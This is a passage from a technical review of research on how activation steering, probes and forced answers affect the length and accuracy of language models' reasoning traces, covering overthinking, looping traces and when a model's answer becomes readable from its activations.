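| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

Vitenko tested random directions as a control, which many of the length experiments lack. On MATH500, three random vectors of the same size made responses 5.2% to 7.6% longer and hardly changed accuracy. On 997 easy GSM8K questions, they either left the length unchanged or increased it by up to 18.9%. The savings therefore depend on the vector's direction.

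It's less clear that the descriptions matter. The autoencoder captures 63% of the variation in the model's states on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning traces, and its descriptions include made-up details. Vitenko didn't test whether handwritten sentences about checking and continuing, fed directly to the second model, would give a similar direction.

### Removing doubt without removing checks

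On GSM8K and MATH500, VERS removed about 90% of the paragraphs that Vitenko's detector counted as doubt. In an earlier test with steering at every paragraph break, it removed 99% to 100%, and the effect was as strong in the 50th paragraph as in the first. Random vectors barely changed the share of such paragraphs in that test.

The detector matches English words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify", so it misses checks worded differently. The steered model's geometric check on the ellipse problem contained none of these phrases. When Vitenko banned the words that open checking paragraphs instead of steering the model, it kept checking the ellipse in Chinese. On the competition problems, full-strength steering made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its responses, so doubt probably fell by less than the detector measured there.

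Vectors that remove similar amounts of doubt can also shorten traces by different amounts. Vitenko built another vector from the difference in means between states before ordinary paragraphs and states before "Wait" paragraphs. In a small test, both vectors removed about 90% of the detected doubt, but VERS shortened the median trace by 55%, while the other vector shortened it by only 27%. VERS must have changed something else, perhaps how the model worked through its ordinary steps.

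Simpler methods came fairly close. A prompt asking for concise solutions cut tokens by 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no change in accuracy. On the 400 MATH problems, banning the doubt words at the start of paragraphs cut tokens by 24.8% and accuracy by 2.62 points, while VERS at half strength cut tokens by 29.8% and accuracy by 1.62 points. Full strength saved only another 2.4 percentage points of tokens but nearly doubled the accuracy loss, to 3.12 points. Huang and colleagues describe this levelling-off.

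### Why harder problems lose more

On MATH500, VERS did not lower accuracy on the easiest problems but lowered it by 8.2 points on level 5. The 134 level 5 problems account for about 2.2 of the 3.05 points lost overall. This would make sense if a larger share of the checks is necessary on hard problems, though strong steering might also disrupt difficult calculations in some other way.

Larger models also lost accuracy. Vitenko fitted linear maps that carried the direction into Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters and tuned the strength for each model. On the 400 MATH problems, the three larger models used 30% to 35% fewer tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the competition problems, they lost between 3.2 and 5.6 points. The MATH problems couldn't have revealed much damage, since these models solved at least 97.8% of them without steering.

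Vitenko also tested how much useful reasoning remains once an answer has settled. The model worked on 387 mostly grade-school questions until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Returning that answer immediately gave an accuracy of 39.5%, whereas letting the model continue gave 53.2%. With VERS switched on from that point, accuracy was 53.0% (the interval for the difference was −3.2 to +2.7 points), and the model wrote another 588 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,388. On these questions, about a quarter of the further reasoning seemed to be enough to correct the settled answers that were wrong as often as the full amount did.

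Ideally, steering would preserve useful checks. To attempt this, Vitenko built the steering direction only from checks that hadn't changed a right answer. This direction was almost identical to one built from checks that had corrected a wrong answer (cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99), and it shortened traces with a similar loss of accuracy.

A linear probe was somewhat better at identifying useful checks. Given one paragraph break before a useful check and one before anything else, it ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time. Vitenko used the probe to skip steering whenever it predicted a useful check. This saved 20.1% of tokens and was no more accurate than skipping the same share of paragraph breaks at random, which saved 29.5%.

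Much of this failure probably occurs because useful checks are rare. If 1.8% of checks are useful, and a probe flags three quarters of the useful ones and one quarter of the others, only about 5% of the flagged checks will be useful. Steering also changes the model's later states, so a probe trained on unsteered traces may become less reliable.

### Raising the model's confidence

Cheng and colleagues expected a model to stop once it is confident enough, so they looked for a direction in its activations that represents confidence. Each time a model proposed an answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. They then subtracted the average activation for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ones.

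Adding this vector at the end of an answer proposal lowered the chance of a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" by about 22 percentage points in two of the models and 34 in the third. Models tend to be more confident late in a trace, so the vector could have reflected position rather than confidence. To check this, Cheng and colleagues built a new vector from high and low ratings matched for position. It kept 89% of the effect on backtracking, so position explains little of the effect.

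The researchers also subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones, which gave a direction for committing to an answer. This direction changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it barely affected the ratings, and the two directions were almost at right angles. In Olmo 3 32B, the commitment direction favours the first token of the end-of-thinking marker, while the confidence direction favours words such as "flawless". Since two nearly unrelated directions can shorten the same traces, it is hard to call either one the model's length control.

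Switching on the confidence direction after the model proposed an answer mid-trace shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Increasing the strength didn't always shorten it further. In Qwen3 32B, a strength of 0.25 cut 618 tokens and 0.5 cut no more than that, while 0.75 made the rest of the trace 2,170 tokens longer and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points.

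In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly from the start, at a strength of 0.1. In a further test, they began steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens. The table gives the average changes in length and accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | Steering from the start | Steering after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
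| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2%; −2.3 points | −7.1%; −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −8.4%; −0.4 points | −3.0%; +0.4 points |
| Distilled 32B | −20.0%; −1.2 points | −10.4%; −0.7 points |

On the 2026 AIME, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% without steering to 75.8% with steering from the start, and was 79.2% with the delay. The fall to 75.8% was 6 answers out of 120, and its interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes a model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped. But the distilled model, which scored 63.3% without steering, did worse with the delay (58.3%) than with steering from the start (60.8%). Part of the average recovery with the delay also occurs because a typical GSM8K trace ends long before 5,000 tokens and so is never steered.

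One of Olmo's traces shows the effect of the added confidence. The problem asks for the smallest size of a set with a certain property, and the right answer is 107. Olmo had already proposed answers many times. Without steering, it proposed 107 again and then considered whether a smaller set might exist. With steering, it wrote that it kept arriving at 107 and would go with that. It gave no new argument, and it might have accepted a wrong answer because it kept arriving at it.

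The results on harder questions confirm this risk. Cheng and colleagues continued Olmo's traces from 65 wrong proposed answers to questions it could sometimes get right. Olmo reached the right answer in 42 of 260 continuations without steering and in 28 with strong steering towards confidence. When the proposed answer was right, on questions Olmo sometimes got wrong, it lost the right answer in 20 of 272 continuations without steering and in 11 with the same steering. The steering made Olmo more likely to keep whatever answer it had, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often that answer is already right.

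Without steering, states further along the confidence direction were more likely to belong to a final proposal in Olmo and Qwen, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, although steering shortened that model's traces the most. At least in that model, steering along the direction can change when the model stops, even though natural variation along it doesn't explain when the model normally stops.

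### A backtracking direction in a base model

The models distilled from R1 may backtrack using an internal direction that their base models already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived a direction for backtracking from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its distilled 8B model. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations didn't. They conclude that the later training repurposed an existing representation.

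If they are right, the direction had another role before it was connected to backtracking, perhaps marking uncertainty or contradiction in ordinary text. Suppressing it could then affect more than the number of checks, and counting "Wait" paragraphs wouldn't detect those other effects.

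## Lengthening traces from the inside

A trace can get longer because the model does more work or because it repeats itself, and a token count doesn't distinguish the two. Accuracy is a weaker check on lengthening than on shortening, because a trace padded with useless text may still end in the right answer, whereas losing a necessary step usually leads to a wrong one.

### The region where traces end

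In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed ThinkEdit) looked for the internal state that a model reaches when it is ready to stop. They compared the base, instruction-tuned and distilled reasoning versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered GSM8K questions in numbered steps labelled "Step", as the prompt asked, with a fixed marker before the final answer. The researchers then took the residual-stream vector at the token just before each step label and at the one just before the answer marker.

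A linear probe can distinguish the vectors from just before the answer marker from the others. In the distilled model, it did so with over 99% accuracy even at the earliest layer, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. At that layer, a vector reflects little more than the current token, so some of this separation probably comes from how each model punctuates the end of a solution. But punctuation is less likely to explain why the probes also reached 92% at their best layer on responses to a prompt that didn't ask for any format.

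Training for reasoning doesn't seem to have created the region. Probes fitted to the base model identified the end states of the other two models with 94% to 100% accuracy at their best layers.

To get a steering vector at one layer, Sun, Dong and colleagues subtracted each step's vector from the end vector of the same solution. For a solution with *K* steps, the average difference is

*s* = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*h*(end) − *h*(step *k*)]

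They then averaged this difference over the training problems. Subtracting within one solution removes the effect of the problem's difficulty but not the effect of position, because the end always comes after the steps.

Adding α*s* with a positive α moves the model towards the end region and shortens the trace, while a negative α moves it away and lengthens the trace. The researchers steered five layers at a time, either in the middle of the model (13 to 17) or at the end (27 to 31). They describe adding the vector at the token just before the answer marker. That could prolong a trace that was about to end but couldn't shorten it, so the shortening must involve earlier tokens as well.

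### How far the trace can stretch

Length changed roughly monotonically with α up to a strength of 0.8 in either direction. Accuracy changed by about 1% up to a strength of 0.4, and fewer than 1% of traces fell into loops up to 0.5. Beyond 0.8, the extra length came from the model repeating the same steps. Between 0.5 and 0.8, some of the change in length may already come from looping.

These strengths are larger than they look. At a single layer, a strength of 1 shifts the state by the distance between an average step state and an average end state. The additions at five layers accumulate, so if the five vectors are similar, a strength of 0.8 shifts the later layers by about four times that distance. Even 0.4 shifts them by about twice that distance, so perhaps it is surprising that accuracy held up so well.

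Stable accuracy doesn't show that the added text was useful. In a separate test at a strength of 0.05, steering away from the end region on every question gave the instruction-tuned model six more correct answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K with the last layers (0.45 percentage points) and five more with the middle layers (0.38 points). On MATH500, the middle-layer vector from GSM8K raised accuracy from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more correct answers. Gains this small could be due to chance.

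Inserting text did far more harm. When Sun, Dong and colleagues added "Wait, let me double check" each time the model was about to answer, much as in budget forcing, GSM8K accuracy fell by 30.5 points. A similar sentence beginning with "Hmm" lowered accuracy by 36.0 points, but a new step label lowered it by only 1.6. The model had not been trained to resume its work after "Wait", and it may often have failed to return to the required answer format.

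Intervening only on the 12% of questions for which a probe predicted a wrong answer avoided most of the damage. With the step label, this selective version corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers the probe had flagged and made 14 right answers wrong, a net gain of 12.

### Drawing long reasoning out of other models

If a base model already has an end region, it may also have other components that long reasoning requires. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, tried to bring these out without training. They amplified about 150 individual activations inside the feed-forward networks, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream.

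To choose the values, they collected two responses to each of 160 MATH questions: a long, reflective, correct one from the distilled 7B model and a short, unreflective, wrong one from an ordinary Qwen model. They ran both through the model they wanted to change and looked for the values that differed most. More than half of the values with a large difference were in the last layer. This method can't separate length from correctness or from how the two models typically write.

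In both the base model and the distilled one, the value with the largest difference stays near zero for most of a response, jumps at "Wait" and then fades. Zhao and colleagues imitate this pattern. If *A* is the original value and *t* counts the tokens since "Wait", the new value for Qwen2.5 7B is

*f*(*t*) = 0.17 − 0.033 log(*t* − 0.997)

*A*′ = *A*(1 + α*f*(*t*))

With α = 4 and natural logarithms, this multiplies the value by 2.45 at the first token after "Wait", 1.68 at the second, 1.39 at the tenth and 1.07 at the hundredth. The method also inserts "Wait" at the start of a sentence whenever the previous sentence contained at least five digits. After each insertion, it adds no more for four sentences, so that the model doesn't check the same thing endlessly.

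The table gives accuracy, then average length in tokens, on MATH500 for two base models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 69.2%; 328 | 68.0%; 382 |
| "Wait" only | 66.0%; 377 | 64.0%; 424 |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2%; 329 | 64.2%; 381 |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 66.4%; 385 | 62.6%; 417 |
| "Wait" and fading amplification | 72.0%; 369 | 76.0%; 441 |

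The comparison with "Wait" alone is the most useful, because the lengths are nearly the same. Adding the fading amplification raised accuracy by 6 points in one model and 12 in the other, so it must have changed what the models wrote after "Wait". On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5 7B solved five more while its average response grew only from 436 to 444 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, improved only from 9.8% to 11.8% on MATH500. Amplifying 150 randomly chosen values on the same schedule would show how much the selection matters.

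One of the paper's examples asks how many divisors 196 has. Without the intervention, the model found that 196 = 2² × 7² and wrote down the right formula, but its printed solution stops before using it. With the intervention, it wrote "Wait, I see the mistake here", repeated the factorisation and calculated 3 × 3 = 9. There was no mistake in the earlier work, which only needed finishing, and the model happened to write about a mistake before it finished the calculation.

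These responses are also still short, about a ninth as long as the distilled 7B model's MATH500 traces in Sheng and colleagues' experiments. Responses reached thousands of tokens only when Zhao and colleagues trained a model. They fine-tuned a 32B model on 817 worked examples, changing 1.5% of its parameters, and it averaged 3,754 tokens on the same test.

In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method called GLoRE to transfer a representation of long reasoning to ordinary models. They took 100 mathematics problems, each with an ordinary solution and a long one. The ordinary solutions averaged 401 tokens and the long ones 2,628. For each problem, they took the difference between the middle-layer activations at the last tokens of the two solutions, then averaged these differences to get a vector.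 They added a tenth of this vector once, to the activation at the first token of the prompt, and rescaled the result to that activation's original size. Every later token can attend to that position, so the change can influence the whole response.

GLoRE also adds a vector for the subject matter. It finds the eight stored questions most similar to the new one, averages the activations from their ordinary solutions, and adds a tenth of that average at the last token of the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after both additions.

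| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 72.8% → 76.2% | 13.3% → 26.7% | 30.8% → 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.2% → 51.6% | 3.3% → 16.7% | 20.2% → 30.3% |

Tang and colleagues report that the steered Qwen model wrote longer and more detailed solutions, but length can't explain all of the gains. With only the long-reasoning vector, Qwen scored 74.2% on MATH500 and 32.3% on GPQA. With only the subject vector, which comes entirely from short solutions, it scored 73.4% and 33.8%, so the subject vector helped slightly more on GPQA. The researchers also tuned the steering strengths on MATH500 itself, and each AIME gain is four problems out of 30.

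As a partial control, they replaced the long-reasoning vector with the average activation for ordinary solutions. Qwen then scored 73.6% on MATH500, almost the same as with the subject vector alone, so adding just any vector of this kind isn't enough to raise the score.

Steering had a much larger effect on a hybrid model, which has already learned to write long traces. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers took an 8B model's average activation in its trace mode and subtracted its average in the no-trace mode. They added the resulting vector at one layer while the model answered AIME problems in the no-trace mode. At a strength of 1, accuracy rose from 19% to 60%, although 24% of responses reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. The contrast with the base models suggests that steering is better at activating a trained ability than at adding a new one,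 though the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

Results at the smaller strengths show that length and reflection are only loosely related to accuracy. At a strength of 0.25, average length grew from 2,800 to 3,600 tokens and the number of reflection words doubled, but accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. At 0.5, the model used about as many reflection words as a version trained with reinforcement learning, but it scored 29%, compared with 43% for that version.

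### From a length signal to "Wait"

*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced how a signal about length might turn into words such as "Wait". It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector already favours. The paper applied the lens to the average difference in activations between prompts that request detailed reasoning and prompts that request concise reasoning, and to the model's ordinary activations just before it wrote "Wait". The distilled 7B model wrote "Wait" 535 times, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it 1,553 times.

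| Stage | Distilled 7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length signal | 8–15 | 11–22 | "detailed" or "concise" |
| Turning or concluding | 16–21 | 23–27 | "but" or "so" |
| Reflection | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait", "Hmm" |

Steering along the detailed-minus-concise direction in the length-signal layers changed trace length almost linearly over a stable range of strengths. Steering other groups of layers had less effect, and including neighbouring layers made the model more likely to produce incoherent text. Within the stable range, steering towards detail made "but" more likely relative to "so" in the next group of layers, and then made "Wait" more likely in the last group. Steering towards concision did the opposite. The same pattern appeared before "Hmm" and on medical questions.

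On this account, the length signal changes how likely the model is to backtrack rather than draw a conclusion. That would explain why Zhao and colleagues had to insert "Wait" themselves. Most of the activations they amplified are in the last layers, after the model has chosen between the two. Constant amplification alone raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's MATH500 responses containing reflection only from 10.2% to 11.4%.

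The evidence for the middle stage is weaker than the evidence for the steering effect. A change in an early layer alters everything after it, so "but" and "Wait" could both respond to the steering without one leading to the other. Each model's list of turning words also includes "Wait". A better test would steer the early layers while holding the balance between "but" and "so" at its unsteered value, and check whether "Wait" still became more likely. The names of the early layers also need caution because the prompts contained the words "detailed" and "concise". Those words may appear in the activations partly because the model had just read them.

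### What failed traces do to the average

When a steered model never stops writing, its trace has no natural length. Researchers can drop the trace or count it at the token limit, and either choice can distort the result. Suppose five unsteered traces have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. Steering lengthens the first three by 20% and sends the other two into endless loops. Dropping the loops leaves lengths of 120, 240 and 360, so the median falls from 300 to 240 even though every trace got longer. Counting each loop at a limit of 2,048 tokens raises the mean from 300 to 963, mostly because of text that adds nothing to the reasoning.

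Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, ran into this problem in four ordinary instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, left the response to length steering broadly unchanged. They built their steering vector from pairs of wordy and terse texts. They counted a response as a failure if it reached 2,048 tokens without ending or repeated itself heavily, and they took the median length of the rest. They point out that the remaining responses aren't a fair sample, because steering towards wordiness can cause failures and the failed responses may be the longest.

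Moderate steering lengthened the responses gradually. Qwen's median rose from 203 tokens to 258 as the strength went from 0 to 40. Stronger steering made some responses run on towards the limit. The median among those that still finished reached as high as 725 tokens, and eventually none finished. Shortening had almost no gradual range. Responses shrank by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models began to stop immediately with empty output. Azizi and colleagues achieved larger cuts, but they started with much longer traces, which had more to remove than answers of about 200 tokens.

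The usable range of steering strengths differed greatly between models. Few responses failed between −40 and 40 in Qwen or between −200 and 200 in Gemma, but Mistral's limits were −4 and 4. Part of the difference comes from the scale of each model's activations. The steering vectors all have length 1, while the model's own activation vector has a length of about 267 in Qwen, 403 in Gemma and 10 in Mistral. The largest usable strength is therefore about 15% of the activation vector's length in Qwen, 50% in Gemma and 38% in Mistral.

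Failures also distorted the measured effect of steering on accuracy. Bhandari and Wade had planned to measure accuracy at the strength that produced a set share of the largest change in length. In three of the models, the largest change was a collapse to zero, the length they recorded when every response failed, so the strengths chosen this way were at the edge of the collapse. Steering lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of responses failed at the neighbouring strengths, and by 53 points where at least 30% failed.

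They address this by measuring only at strengths where no more than 10% of responses fail. At full precision, the average accuracy loss then fell to between 0.6 and 2.3 points across the four models. These figures are still rough because each length estimate uses only about ten prompts. The accuracy test also stopped responses at 512 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the length test, so some long responses may have been marked wrong only because they were cut off.

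### Telling added reasoning from added text

The easiest check is the loop rate, the share of traces that repeat themselves or reach the length limit. A researcher can report it next to the average length at every steering strength. This catches the worst failures, but a detector that looks for repeated phrases will miss a model that checks the same sum five times in different words.

Comparing accuracy at an equal token budget also reveals that problem. If steering lengthens responses from 300 tokens to 900, the unsteered model could use the same 900 tokens to generate three separate answers and return the most common one. Steering's extra tokens look worthwhile only if it scores higher than that. Sheng and colleagues' AIME gains from positive steering have not been tested this way. Zhao and colleagues come closer to this comparison, because "Wait" alone produced responses of nearly the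 same length but lower accuracy.

It also helps to count both the answers that steering corrects and those it spoils, because the two can largely cancel out in an average. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering often changed more outcomes, improving some answers and worsening others. The changes in length and backtracking showed no common pattern of better reasoning.

A random-direction control matters even more for lengthening than for shortening, because disturbing a model often makes it write more, as Vitenko's random vectors did on MATH500. Sun, Dong and colleagues report no such control for their end-region vector. Reversing the vector's sign reverses its effect, which suggests that the direction matters, but disturbance could still account for part of the lengthening. The control would also help explain why the model loops at strengths above 0.8. If random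 vectors caused loops at about the same strength, the 0.8 limit would reflect how much disturbance the model can tolerate in any direction.

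## How accuracy depends on trace length

Researchers can also study length without changing anything inside the model, by comparing the lengths of traces that led to right and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues did this and reported that accuracy fell as traces grew past 2,000 tokens. Such comparisons can mislead badly if they pool different questions.

In an invented example, a model answers an easy question ten times, using 400 tokens per run, and is right nine times. It answers a hard question ten times, using 4,000 tokens per run, and is right twice. Eight of the nine wrong runs come from the hard question, so wrong runs average 3,600 tokens. Nine of the eleven right runs come from the easy question, so right runs average about 1,055. Length never varied within either question, so it had no effect there, yet the pooled averages make long traces seem to cause wrong answers. Even if slightly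 longer runs had been right more often on the hard question, right runs would still have been shorter on average across the two questions.

### Comparing runs of the same question

Comparing many runs of a model on the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 runs per question from four open reasoning models, including the full-size R1. The table shows the average trace length in tokens, then accuracy, on 90 competition mathematics problems when they took the shortest run, a random run or the longest run for each problem.

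| Model | Shortest run | Random run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | 7,083; 63.4% | 12,270; 47.7% | 19,098; 28.9% |
| Distilled 32B | 5,791; 60.0% | 11,218; 55.5% | 19,233; 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,109; 71.1% | 14,685; 68.9% | 21,867; 56.7% |
| R1 (670B) | 12,750; 83.3% | 18,954; 78.2% | 24,615; 58.9% |

In three of the four models, choosing the longest run lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points compared with choosing a random run, while choosing the shortest raised it by only 2 to 5. The evidence that unusually long runs are wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that unusually short ones are right. The researchers excluded runs that hit the 32,768-token limit, so endless loops don't explain the result. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the shortest run raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and for R1 it was no better than choosing a random one.

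Harder questions still got longer traces. When Hassid and colleagues split the competition problems into thirds by success rate, the distilled 32B model averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third, 13,300 on the middle third and 15,700 on the hardest. Within each third, right answers had shorter traces than wrong ones. But in the hardest third of GPQA, right answers had traces as long as those of wrong answers or slightly longer, in all four models. Each third still mixes questions of different difficulty, which would normally make the traces for right answers look shorter, so short traces probably have no advantage on the hardest GPQA questions.

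The pattern also appears in programming. *SEER* (2025), a study of trace compression, looked at repeated runs of single problems. On one easy problem, the distilled 7B model's failed runs averaged 2,037 tokens, while its successful runs averaged 850.

None of this shows that the extra length caused the errors. A model that makes a mistake may run into a contradiction, recheck its work and try another approach, which lengthens the trace. In the distilled 32B model, wrong runs contained an average of 352 words such as "wait" and "but", compared with 95 in right runs. Most of that gap could be due to length, but right runs also had fewer of these words than wrong runs of similar length in almost every comparison.

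Users can exploit this pattern to get more accurate answers, whatever its cause. Hassid and colleagues start several runs in parallel, stop the rest once three have finished, and return the most common answer of those three. For the same number of tokens, this was more accurate than letting every run finish and taking the most common answer.

### Which questions are sensitive to length

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH500. They measured each response's length *L* relative to the correct responses to the same question:

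*z* = (*L* − mean correct length) / (standard deviation of correct lengths)

They then plotted accuracy against *z* for three groups of questions. On easy questions, which a model got right more than 75% of the time, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dipped slightly for very long responses. On hard questions, which it got right at most 25% of the time, accuracy stayed low throughout. On partly solvable questions, which fell between these two groups, accuracy peaked at or just below the average length of correct responses and dropped on both sides.

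Part of this contrast comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points. Suppose an unusually long response halves the odds of being right. Accuracy then falls from 50% to 33% on one question, from 95% to about 90% on another, and from 10% to about 5% on a third. The same effect looks more than three times as large on the first, partly solvable question. Comparing odds instead of percentages would show whether the other groups are really less sensitive.

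Partly solvable questions are also rare in these tests. The published counts for Qwen3-4B imply only 20 among the 500 problems in MATH500 and 39 among the 1,319 in GSM8K. Length matters more on harder tests, where more questions are partly solvable.

The "hard" curve also excludes questions with fewer than three correct responses, which He, Zhou and colleagues dropped because computing *z* requires some correct responses. Nearly all the dropped questions had none. More reasoning didn't help with those within the limit of 16,384 tokens, but a model might solve some of them if it could write much more.

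### Why accuracy might peak at a middle length

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also reports that accuracy on a fixed question rises with trace length up to a point and then falls. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds a similar peak across a range of models and ten reasoning tasks, and calls the length at the peak the critical length.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe this inverted U and explain it by the way errors accumulate. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A simplified model shows how the two effects produce a peak. Let *T* be the amount of work in a problem and *N* the number of equal steps. Each step carries a fixed risk *s* of a slip, plus a risk that grows with the square of the step's size:

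accuracy = [(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*(*T*/*N*)²)]^*N*

With *T* = 12 and *s* = *c* = 0.01, accuracy is 66% with 4 steps, 79% with 12 and 67% with 36. With 4 steps, each step is too big, and 36 steps give too many chances to slip. The best number of steps is roughly *T*√(*c*/*s*), so doubling the work (*T*) raises it from 12 to 24. If a more capable model with *c* a quarter as large solves the original problem, the best number is 6 and accuracy rises to 89%. Accuracy peaks in this way because a step's risk grows faster than its size. If doubling a step's size only doubled its risk, splitting the work into more steps would gain almost nothing.

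In controlled experiments, Wu and colleagues also find that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. If this holds generally, the best length is some guide to reasoning load within one model, but 2,000 tokens from a weak model and 2,000 from a strong one don't indicate equal loads. A model's actual trace length may also be far from the best length.

The simplified model never corrects a mistake, whereas reasoning models sometimes do, as in Vitenko's triangle problem. Such corrections would make accuracy fall more slowly after the peak, or not fall at all. The peak may also be hard to find on difficult problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory. In its experiments, the hardest condition had no clear optimum, although very long reasoning still lowered accuracy.

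### The minimum sufficient budget

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how early in a trace a model can already answer correctly. They split each trace into steps at the line breaks. After every step, and also before the first one, they added a sentence announcing that the answer had suddenly become clear, which forced the model to give one. They count the minimum sufficient budget in steps rather than tokens:

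*b* = min { *i* : the answer after the first *i* steps is correct }

The trace length needed for a correct answer is zero if the model can answer without a trace. The researchers call overthinking harmful when the model reaches a correct answer but later ends with a wrong one, and verbose when the answer stays right and the extra tokens are wasted.

The table shows their results for two language models, listing accuracy and then the average number of steps. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the model reached a correct answer but did not keep it.

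| Model and test | No trace | Full trace | Stopping at the first correct answer | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8%; 126 | 77.9%; 29 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3%; 373 | 91.7%; 30 | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4%; 177 | 84.7%; 31 | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9%; 514 | 72.2%; 145 | 33.3% |

Models that take images as well as text also abandoned correct answers. The rate ranged from 4% on questions about simple diagrams to 23% on harder visual mathematics problems. On a question about which animal would decline if gulls disappeared, a model first answered krill, which was right, then switched to herring, although it had written that herring would increase.

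No one can stop at the first correct answer in practice, because that requires knowing the answer. The method also counts lucky guesses. With GPQA's four options, five unrelated guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and a model that wavers over more than a hundred steps has many chances to hit it. Guessing is less of a concern for the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but that test has only 30 problems. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what we would expect from guessing. Requiring the answer to stay correct for several steps before counting it would exclude most lucky guesses.

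A practical rule, stopping the image models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row, did not recover the lost accuracy. It cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the models lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some losses must therefore be temporary, because the models would have returned to the right answer if they had continued.

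The budget seems to reflect something about the questions themselves, since estimates of how many steps each problem needs were moderately correlated across models. The models also wrote long traces for many problems they could have answered with little or no reasoning, so full trace length is a poor measure of how much reasoning those problems required.

### When the answer becomes readable

A forced answer shows what a model produces when stopped. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tried to read the final answer directly from the activations as the trace grew. Their two models, R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (120 billion), were much larger than those in most of the steering experiments. They tested them on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, and on the harder GPQA.

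Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, probably because only some tokens carry information about the answer. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and predict the answer from the weighted average of their activations. They compared these probes with forced answers and with a second language model, which they used to check whether the trace so far had settled on an answer.

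On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer accurately from the start of the trace, well before the reader of the text could identify it. On GPQA, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. The researchers call a trace performative if it still presents the question as open after the answer is readable. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability over 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

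They summarise the contrast using the difference between the rates at which the reader's accuracy and the probe's accuracy improved. In R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA. In GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its GPQA traces may be partly performative too.

The probe may predict the model's final answer early in a trace, but later reasoning can still change that answer. In one trace, the probe reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2, but R1 then identified the question as being about Python 3 and corrected itself. Across R1's MMLU-Redux traces, changes of approach and sudden realisations were about half as frequent when the probe stayed above 90% throughout as in other traces. These passages therefore reflect something about the model's internal state, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link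 between their exact position and changes in the probe's predictions.

Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, presumably for other thresholds. Much of the trace can therefore be removed on average, though doing so still loses a few points of accuracy.

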